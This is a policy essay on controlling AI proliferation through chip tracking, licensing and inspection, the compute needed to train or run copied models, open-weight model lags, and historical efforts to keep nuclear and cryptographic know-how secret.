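The proposal for AI chips that is closest to becoming law would verify their location. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the computer times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond,

greatest possible distance = 300 km × (reply time in milliseconds) / 2

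A chip that answers a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply. The chip's owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so the chip can't appear closer than it is.

Each chip holds its own private key, and the manufacturer keeps the matching public keys, which can verify signatures but not create them. An owner who extracted a chip's private key could load it onto an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would then answer location checks in place of a chip in Shanghai. Because the keys differ, the owner would have to repeat the extraction for each chip, unless a software flaw exposed all the keys. Taking a chip offline is easier, and although this looks suspicious, the chip keeps working.

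An update could add the check to some chips already sold. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia's H100s. Lawful customers would install the update if they had to, but smugglers would not.

The method gives only a rough location, which is enough to tell one country from another. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* mentions reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to guard against theft. A smuggler, unlike Alphabet, will try to defeat the tracking.

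A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes how suppliers sent chips to Megaspeed without a licence because on paper it was based in Singapore. A location check would not have flagged the chips that stayed at Megaspeed's sites, even if a Chinese company controlled them. It could have flagged the tens of thousands that Nvidia could not find there. It would also have covered chips that Megaspeed reportedly bought from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

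### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced a location tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers use it to prove the identity and location of their chips to BIS. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, describes the announcement as a change from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

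The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman and physicist who once designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

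Congress had not passed the bill by 5 December 2026, but it was close to doing so. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. This was the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and McGuire expects the chip measures to become law by the end of the year.

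The Chip Security Act may require less than its supporters suggest. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Periodic on-site audits would count as a mechanism, so the department could choose them over electronic checks. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises a stricter Senate version, which requires location verification within 180 days and a study of further measures, including protection against tampering. The final text could follow either version or neither.

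The bill also says that nobody may read it as requiring a kill switch, or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The bill would therefore alert officials to a smuggled chip but not lock it, so the chip would keep working while they tried to find it.

### Licences that expire

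Foster wants to go further and stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to do this, and he now intends to introduce one in the new year, according to Newsroom America. In the usual design, each chip checks for a signed, unexpired licence that names it. With 90-day licences and evenly spread renewal dates, a batch of stolen chips would stop working after 45 days on average, and all of them within 90.

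The manufacturer or government that issues the licences holds the signing key. The key is a file, and a thief who copied it could write licences for every chip in the world. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring signatures from several organisations. If three organisations each have an independent 5% chance of having their key stolen in a given year, the chance that all three keys are stolen that year is one in 8,000. But any one of the three could then shut down every chip by refusing to sign.

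An owner with physical access could interfere with the chip's timekeeping, perhaps by cutting its power or feeding it a false date. A chip can instead count its operations and stop after a fixed number, but the owner may find a way to reset the counter. The owner could also disturb the power supply at the moment of the check, as Gaasedelen did with the Xbox One.

Expiring licences give the issuer an unusually good way to distribute fixes, because it can refuse to renew a chip's licence until the owner installs an update. This fails if an exploit has already disabled the licence check, or if the chip was sold without a licence system, since its owner would have no reason to add one.

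### Limits on linking chips together

Chips training the same model must keep exchanging data, so a manufacturer could limit this kind of training by slowing the connections between chips while leaving each chip at full speed. In a more flexible version, chips would check one another's signatures and form fast connections only within an approved group. The manufacturer would hold the keys that define the groups, whereas a limit built permanently into the circuits needs no keys.

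A US export rule has already led to a simple version of this kind of lock. The October 2022 rule covered only chips with both high processing speed and fast connections, so Nvidia made the H800 for China, with connections less than half as fast as the H100's. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, partly by arranging the work so that slow connections delayed it less. The United States dropped connection speed from the rule's test in October 2023.

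DeepSeek didn't need to tamper with its chips. An owner who needed to could try to forge the signatures that define a group, or send data through the ordinary connections that every chip needs to receive its work. Training methods that exchange updates only once in hundreds of steps weaken both kinds of limit. Nobody can remove a limit in the circuits by downloading a file, but the manufacturer also can't tighten it after sale, and only the version that uses signatures could be fixed then.

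### Attestation

Attestation is a chip's signed report of what software it is running. When the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of that software and signs it with its private key. An inspector compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions and checks the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a real chip. Nvidia's H100 can already do this, because some cloud customers want proof that nobody has altered the machines that handle their data.

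The report identifies the software but not what it is used for, and the same approved program can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Inspectors would need further evidence about the work. The mining limiter shows that forbidden work is hard to recognise by its pattern when the user can disguise it.

Physical access is also a serious weakness. In October 2025 academic researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel processors by connecting equipment that cost less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. Intel does not claim that its system resists such attacks. A cloud customer may accept that risk because the cloud company has a reputation to protect, but an inspector can't, since the owner of the chips may be the one cheating.

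If the manufacturer learns that someone has extracted a key, it can add the key to a list of keys that inspectors reject, without touching the chip. It can also send out updates and refuse to certify any chip that lacks them. Neither step helps if the theft goes unnoticed.

### Living rooms and data centres

Microsoft could not inspect Xboxes in their owners' homes, but large data centres are few and easy to see, and a government can make inspection a condition of buying the chips. Suppose a site should hold 10,000 chips, but its owner has tampered with or sold 5% of them. If an inspector checks 60 chips at random, the chance of finding at least one problem is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

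Inspections and electronic checks can also each catch cheating that the other misses. The dummy servers alleged in the Supermicro case, for example, could not have produced a real chip's signature, and an inspector can look for the equipment needed to extract a key. Rehman points out that visits must be random or at very short notice, because "periodic" audits give owners time to prepare. BIS has few staff, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and location reports could help it decide which sites to visit.

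These advantages apply mostly to lawful sites in cooperative countries. American inspectors can't visit a data centre in China, so a lock on smuggled chips would have to survive physical attack on its own, just as a lock on a game console must. Its attackers would also have far more money than people who break console locks. At about $18,000 each, 50,000 H100s are worth $900 million, so a smuggler could spend $10 million on breaking the lock and use only about 1% of the chips' value.

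Locks can also harm people who follow the rules. A remote off-switch gives hackers a new target, and a fault in the licensing system could stop chips that run hospitals or banks. Shorter licences make this worse, because they leave less time to repair the system before chips stop. Location reports are much safer in this respect, since a chip that fails to send one keeps running. But they show the company or government that collects them where a customer's computers are, and reports about the chips' work would show more.

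Foreign buyers may not accept these controls. In July 2025 Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and the company replied that its chips had "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A year later Beijing denounced the American chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues, however, that location checks would help exports, because BIS could approve more sales if it knew where the chips went.

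That argument is plausible for a company in Malaysia that would otherwise get no chips at all. But the buyer has to trust that the chip reports its location and does nothing else. A later law or secret order could add an off-switch through the same kind of update that delivers security fixes, and the buyer might not find out until someone used it.

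## How much computing power a copied model still needs

Chip controls can limit what people do with a copied model only while the dangerous uses need many chips. The number needed depends on whether someone wants to train such a model from scratch, run one copy of an existing model, or run it on a large scale.

### Training, running and running at scale

Training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, took far more computing power than running a copy does. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of the chips' top speed, that would occupy about 1,600 H100s for 90 days. The trained model takes up 63 gigabytes, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), so it fits in the memory of a single H100.

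Memory usually sets the minimum for running a copy, because the computer has to hold all the weights at once:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but anyone can round the weights to 8 or 4 bits, usually with a small loss of quality. A model with 27 billion weights needs 54 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits but 15 gigabytes at about 4 bits, which a gaming graphics card can hold.

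| Open-weight model | Weights | Bits per weight | Memory | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | About 4 | 15 GB | A gaming card with 32 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | About 4 | 63 GB | One H100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | Mostly 2 | 81 GB | A laptop with 128 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 8 | About 750 GB | A server with eight H200s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | About 1,400 GB | Two such servers |

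Kimi K3 was by far the largest open-weight model when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced it in July 2026, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Even so, the sixteen H200s in the table would cost only about $290,000 at the prices in the Supermicro smuggling case, and people can also rent them.

Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight used for each *token*, a word or part of a word that it reads or writes. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion, so each token takes about 10 billion operations. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows models up to 100 million tokens per attempt at a simulated attack on a company's network. An attempt of that length with gpt-oss-120b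 would take about 10¹⁸ operations. An attacker could make nearly 5 million such attempts before using as much computing power as it took to train the model.

Running a model at scale can still take a lot of chips. Suppose a fraudster wants to hold a million conversations a day, each 10,000 tokens long, and one data-centre chip can produce 5,000 tokens a second by serving many conversations at once. The fraudster would need about 23 chips. If the fraud worked only when the model reasoned 100 times as long before each reply, they would need about 2,300. A chip shortage would hardly affect the first operation but could easily stop the second.

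### Why a given capability gets cheaper

Someone who has no copy must train a model, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained what happens as training gets cheaper. They wrote the performance p that a developer gets for an investment of i dollars as

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here fₕ(i) is the number of operations that i dollars buy, and fₐ turns those operations into performance. Better chips improve fₕ, and better methods improve fₐ, which is called *algorithmic efficiency*. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

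An improvement in either function lets more people afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. It also lets everyone get more performance for the same money, the *performance effect*. The largest developers therefore tend to reach each new capability first, even as older ones spread.

The model implies a simple formula for how far behind a smaller developer will be. If a large developer spends B, a small one spends b, and the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then

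delay in years = log(B/b) / log(g)

A group with $10 million is 3.3 years behind a company with $1 billion if costs fall fourfold a year, and 1.8 years behind if they fall thirteenfold. This assumes that both have the same methods and fixed budgets. Pilz and colleagues expected the leaders' advantage to be larger in practice, because the leaders were increasing their spending faster than others and keeping some methods to themselves.

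The gap closes where extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program adds little. Some dangerous uses may work the same way. If a certain level of skill is enough to break into a hospital's computers, an attacker whose model has reached that level doesn't need a better one.

The delay also ends early if somebody releases or steals the weights of a capable enough model.

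### How fast the cost falls

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two widely used estimates. A dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability about threefold a year. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching the same capability about fourfold a year, so a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $25 million after one year, $6.3 million after two and $1.6 million after three.

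The newest estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. In 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Including the same improvement in hardware raises the best guess from tenfold to thirteenfold a year.

| Yearly fall in cost | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
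|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold (Epoch's low figure) | $38 million | $15 million | $5.7 million |
| 4-fold (the older estimates) | $25 million | $6.3 million | $1.6 million |
| 13-fold (Epoch's best guess) | $7.7 million | $590,000 | $46,000 |
| 65-fold (Epoch's high figure) | $1.5 million | $24,000 | $360 |

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, estimates an even higher rate, although it is hard to believe that anyone will reproduce a $100 million model for $360 in three years. The paper tracks the least computing power that any model had needed to reach each score on an index of benchmarks.

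Epoch AI explains why these estimates vary so much. Developers often don't publish how much computing power they used, so researchers have only a few models to compare at each level of capability. Some of the statistical methods wrongly assume that every developer has equally good software at any given time. Developers also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

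Some of the measured progress may be available only to developers with access to a stronger model. Epoch AI thinks much of the progress comes from better training data, including data from distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the model it learned from and took 3% of the computing power.

Another part of the progress may depend on the size of the training run. The *transformer*, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older one around 2017. In small experiments described in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), it cut the computing power needed for the same result by a factor of 6.3 in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of 26 in a run thirty times larger. A group limited to small runs therefore gains less from the same published method. Extrapolating to much larger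 runs, the study attributes 88% of the efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help more in larger runs.

If much of the progress appears only because developers keep training larger models, a cap on training runs would also slow the progress that makes the cap less effective. But the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data probably explains that improvement, and a cap on computing power would not stop people from collecting or writing better data.

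The same rates show how long a limit based on the number of chips would last. Suppose a dangerous capability today takes 32,000 H100s running for 90 days, enough for 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms improve threefold a year, 760 H100s, the threshold in the latest American export rule, could do the same job in the same 90 days after 3.4 years of progress, and a single H100 could after 9.4 years. If they improve tenfold a year, this would take 1.6 and 4.5 years. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

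### Whether long reasoning makes copied weights less useful

In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It did better on hard mathematics problems when it reasoned for longer, so developers could improve results by using more computing power for inference instead of for training.

Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a thief gains less by copying a model if most progress comes from using more computing power on each task. He imagines that training stays at about the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while the computing power used for each task grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights saves the thief the cost of a GPT-4-scale training run, which falls about fourfold a year, but the thief still has to pay for a hundred times as much inference. If the thief served as many customers as the leading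 companies do, inference would cost far more than the training would have. Open-weight models would be less useful, and less dangerous, for the same reason.

By Ord's rule of thumb, using ten times as much inference compute is worth about 10⁰·⁷, or five, times as much training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute of a stronger one therefore needs about 27 times as much inference to match it, since 27⁰·⁷ ≈ 10, and a model with a hundredth needs about 720 times as much. Ord argues from this that legal thresholds based on training compute may fail, because a model well below the threshold could perform like one above it.

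In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) emphasise the danger from weaker models. They cite a Qwen model with only 4 billion weights that matched OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers made it generate many answers and combine them repeatedly. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Many safety measures rely on closed models staying ahead of open ones, so Goemans and colleagues worry that criminals will use extra inference to close the gap. They add that once people know how to build a *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, that knowledge spreads freely.

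Ord agrees with Goemans and colleagues that inference can replace some training. They reach different conclusions partly because Ord considers someone who wants to run a model at the scale a large company would, whereas a criminal may need only a few good answers. AISI estimated that an attempt at its simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost $46 if it used all 100 million tokens. An attempt costing 27 times as much would come to about $1,200, which many criminals could afford. A thousand attempts at that higher price would cost about $1.2 million.

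But extra inference doesn't always help. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. A stronger model can make better use of the extra tokens. The Decoder reports a study by Lyptus Research in which raising the token budget of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million increased the length of the hacking tasks it could do, measured by the time they take a human expert, from about 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours.

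Ord expects long reasoning to help most where the model can check its own solutions, as in mathematics and programming. Hacking often fits, because a model can run an attack on a test machine and see whether it works. Work that must be tested in a laboratory gives much slower feedback, so extra chips help less.

The value of a stolen copy also depends on whether developers use inference during training or only when someone runs the finished model. Ord describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go. The model first chose its moves with the help of a long search through possible continuations. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the results of that search without doing it, and repeated the process with the improved model. If language-model developers do something similar, a stolen copy of their weights will contain much of the benefit of the long reasoning.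 Ord's argument that copied weights lose value therefore applies only to inference that has to be repeated each time someone uses the model.

### Falling inference prices

Ord's barrier is lower if inference is cheap, and the price of inference has fallen quickly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the price of inference at the performance level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. It also cites an Epoch AI study in which prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance.

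The higher figures can mislead, because a model with a low price per token may use many more tokens for each answer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) avoids this problem by tracking the cost of completing a whole benchmark. For frontier models, the price of a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold. At those rates, a task that needs 100 times as much inference as someone can afford today becomes affordable in two to three years.

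Listed prices are only a rough guide to what an attacker would pay. For example, AISI bases its estimate of $1.19 for the same 100 million tokens with DeepSeek V4-Pro on the developer's price, and warns that real computing costs may differ. An attacker who wants to avoid a company's monitoring has to own or rent the chips, and one who runs only a few jobs can't spread the cost of a server over thousands of users as a company does.

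Gomes points out that cheap inference doesn't let a country train its own models. That matters to a government that wants independence from foreign suppliers, but much less to a criminal who already has a copy of a model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

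Chips are still scarce for large operations. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. But demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anyone who wants to run thousands of agents for months has to outbid businesses that want the same chips. Ord's argument is most convincing for operations of this size, particularly soon after a new capability appears, when it is still expensive to run. The scarcity of chips offers little protection against someone who needs only one successful attack and can wait a year for the price to fall.

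### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch used an index that combines many benchmarks to find the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's leading open model. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. An earlier study found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

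Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on benchmarks that their developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month lag into one of nearly eight months. Companies also keep some of their strongest models private, so Epoch cannot include them.

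Government tests give broadly similar results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall capabilities as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In spring 2026, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

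In July, AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. But the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large gains in April, and AISI did not assume that open models would match them as quickly. The next open model it tested, Kimi K3, did not match them as quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes it as significantly below the most recent frontier models. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open model on its hacking index, six to seven months behind.

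| Models compared with the best closed ones | Measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, general ability | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| Best open-weight model, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Best models that run on one gaming card | August 2025 | 6–12 months |

The figure for gaming cards comes from Epoch AI and is more than a year old. It applies to models that run on a single top-of-the-range card, which then cost less than $2,500. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

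Small models have improved a lot since then. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. The best model's score on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. Qwen3.6 27B, which needs only 15 gigabytes, scored 46. These scores are for the full versions of the models, and the compressed copies that fit on a laptop would do slightly worse.

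In a talk reported by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman forecast that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one gaming card by late 2027, and called this conservative. On the Artificial Analysis index, this had already happened by August 2026, when Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 and GLM-5.2 scored 51 (Tunguz, *Birds Don't Fly Like Planes, Neither Does AI*). If the two models are equally capable, and CAISI was right to compare GLM-5.2 with a closed model from December 2025, a gaming card could run a model about eight months behind the frontier. But one index is weak evidence that Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion weights, can do everything GLM-5.2 can with 753 billion, especially in long tasks such as AISI's simulated attack.

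## Expert labour and secret methods

Anyone who wants a model that nobody has released or leaked has to train one. Training requires both chips and people who know how to do it.

Experts also have skills they have never put into words, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running or why a training run has started to go wrong. These skills fall between an expert's hours, which are rival, and written methods, which are non-rival. An expert who teaches such a skill still has it afterwards, but the teaching takes months of both people's time. Suppose each expert can train one newcomer every two years. Ten experts would then become 320 in ten years, whereas the number of copies of a popular file can double in hours.

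### Unwritten skill in nuclear weapons design

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied this kind of skill in a 1995 article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words or symbols, and that perhaps nobody can.

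MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that weapons designers pass on much of their skill in person. If a generation of designers retired without successors, a government that later wanted a bomb would have to do part of the inventing again. In a newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they rejected the common view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented.

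Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi in interviews that computer simulations of a warhead are only approximations, and that it takes experience to know when to trust them. The two researchers also cited historical evidence. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but Soviet scientists did not test a near copy until August 1949. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, although British scientists had worked on the American one.

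These delays are weak evidence, because both countries also had to make the plutonium. The first Soviet production reactor started up in June 1948, only 14 months before the test.

Fogbank, a secret material in some American warheads, is a clearer case. The United States stopped making it around 1989 and dismantled the plant. When it needed more in the 2000s, few records remained and most of the staff had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product was faulty until they discovered that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential. The original workers hadn't known this, so they could not have written it down.

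The best-known evidence on the other side is an American experiment from the 1960s. According to Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, the weapons laboratory at Livermore picked three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts thought would work. But nobody built it, and the three had some help from experienced designers, who told them what the result would have been whenever they described a test they wanted to run.

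Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back in* contrasts the writer Jonathan Schell's view that nobody can erase nuclear knowledge with the view of Christopher Ford, an arms-control official, that weapons design is "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". Both could be right, since documents can survive after skills are lost. It is harder to say how much the skill matters, a question Dennis raises in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* after listing other things a nuclear programme needs, including enriched uranium, processing plants, money and a test site. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament permanent, alongside dismantling materials and institutions.

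The need for unwritten skill probably slows the spread of AI less than it slows the spread of nuclear weapons. AI researchers change employers often, and much of their work ends up as code. An inexperienced team can also learn by trial and error, which is much easier with training runs than with nuclear explosions. But each failed run uses up chip time, so inexperience holds a team back most when chips are scarce.

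### Visas, travel limits and refusal

Governments can influence where experts work, most obviously through visas. The think tank MacroPolo tracked researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference and counted roughly the top fifth as top-tier. In 2022, 47% of these top-tier researchers had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States.

| Where top-tier AI researchers worked | 2019 | 2022 |
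|---|---|---|
| United States | 59% | 42% |
| China | 11% | 28% |

When a country turns away a foreign researcher, it loses that person's hours and another country, possibly a competitor, gains them. In September 2025 the United States introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign specialists. A fee like this may stop some returning staff from taking secrets home, but it also pushes labour, a rival input, towards other countries. It has little effect on people who never planned to come. A Hoover Institution study found in 2025 that more than half of the roughly 200 researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China.

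A government can also forbid its own people to help. In October 2022 the United States required its citizens and residents to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, and some Americans at Chinese companies stopped work within days. The companies lost those workers' future labour, but the remaining staff kept whatever they had already learned from them.

China has tried to keep experts at home. Press reports in early 2025 said that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and that some DeepSeek staff had been required to hand in their passports. Companies use milder methods. Google DeepMind reportedly paid some departing British staff not to work for competitors for up to a year, by which time their knowledge would be partly out of date. Californian law makes such agreements unenforceable, so researchers there can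 move between laboratories immediately.

Sastry and colleagues think civil liberties should limit controls on experts, with a few exceptions, some of them contentious, such as funding research and education and granting or denying visas. Officials would also struggle to identify which experts to control. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary between fields.

Researchers can withhold their own labour without raising these objections. In 2018, staff protests led Google to give up its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Sastry and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey in which many AI researchers said they would probably take part in workplace activism if asked to work on something they objected to. But the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other companies, including Palantir. A refusal removes only the labour of those who refuse,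 so it stops a project only when replacements are scarce.

### The cryptography dispute of 1977

Attempts to control methods go back further in cryptography. Sastry and colleagues cite RSA as a method that the American government failed to restrict, but the dispute centred on earlier work at Stanford. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a system in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Although they had used no secret material, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine.

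In July 1977 an NSA employee named J. A. Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that it might be breaking arms-export law by publishing cryptography papers. He did not name Hellman, but he listed the journal issues that contained Hellman's articles. A Stanford lawyer thought publication was legal and promised to defend Hellman, but warned that Hellman would have to serve any jail sentence himself. That October Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference, because the lawyer thought a court case would be harder on the students than on a tenured professor. The government took no action.

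Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), he cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. But Inman later sought a law restricting cryptographic research. The NSA's history describes the bill as "dead on arrival". He then arranged for researchers to voluntarily submit papers for review before publication. This system lasted about ten years, until there was too much cryptography to review.

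By then RSA was public. Three researchers at MIT had devised it, a practical public-key system, and *Scientific American* described it in August 1977. The researchers offered the technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it. The NSA had reviewed and approved the grant application for the work because its wording was too general to reveal what the research would produce. Officials who want to hold back a method have to recognise it before anyone has invented it. When the NSA considered a secrecy order on a speech scrambler in 1978, its own specialists thought it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many similar designs were already public, according to Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021).

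The NSA had more success with standards. It asked IBM to shorten the keys in the Data Encryption Standard, which banks used widely, from 64 bits to 48, and IBM agreed to 56. An attacker who tries every key has 2⁵⁶ possibilities to test instead of 2⁶⁴, so a search that would have taken 256 days takes one. Companies could use stronger methods, but most kept to the standard because they wanted systems that worked with everyone else's.

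Inman later recalled that strong encryption had spread more slowly than he had feared because few people outside governments wanted it. RSA eventually protected much of the internet's traffic. In December 2026, American agencies and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to newer methods, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #197*.

The British government kept the same ideas secret far longer. According to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had developed both the Diffie–Hellman technique and what became RSA by 1973. GCHQ did not disclose this until 1997, 24 years later, although outsiders had worked out everything important within about four years.

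Rediscovery of this kind sets methods apart from weights. Nobody will arrive at the same billions of numbers by chance, but two teams working on the same problem may well find the same method. Suppose each of n holders has a chance p of leaking a method in any year, and each of m competitors has a chance q of discovering it independently. If all these events are independent, the chance that no competitor has it after t years is

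(1 − p)ⁿᵗ × (1 − q)ᵐᵗ

A single holder with a 5% chance of leaking a file each year has an 86% chance of keeping it secret for three years. If the secret is a method, and four competitors each have a 20% chance of discovering it independently each year, the chance falls to 6%. Better security reduces the risk of a leak but does not prevent competitors from discovering the method themselves.

### How long AI methods stay secret

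AI laboratories used to publish most of their methods. In February 2019 OpenAI described how it had built its language model GPT-2 but held back the full version for nine months because it feared misuse. Six months after the announcement, two young researchers at Brown University released a comparable model that they had trained themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published almost nothing about the training. Sastry and colleagues expected other leading laboratories to become more secretive. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying papers it considered strategically important by six months, which suggests the company expected most of the advantage to last about that long.

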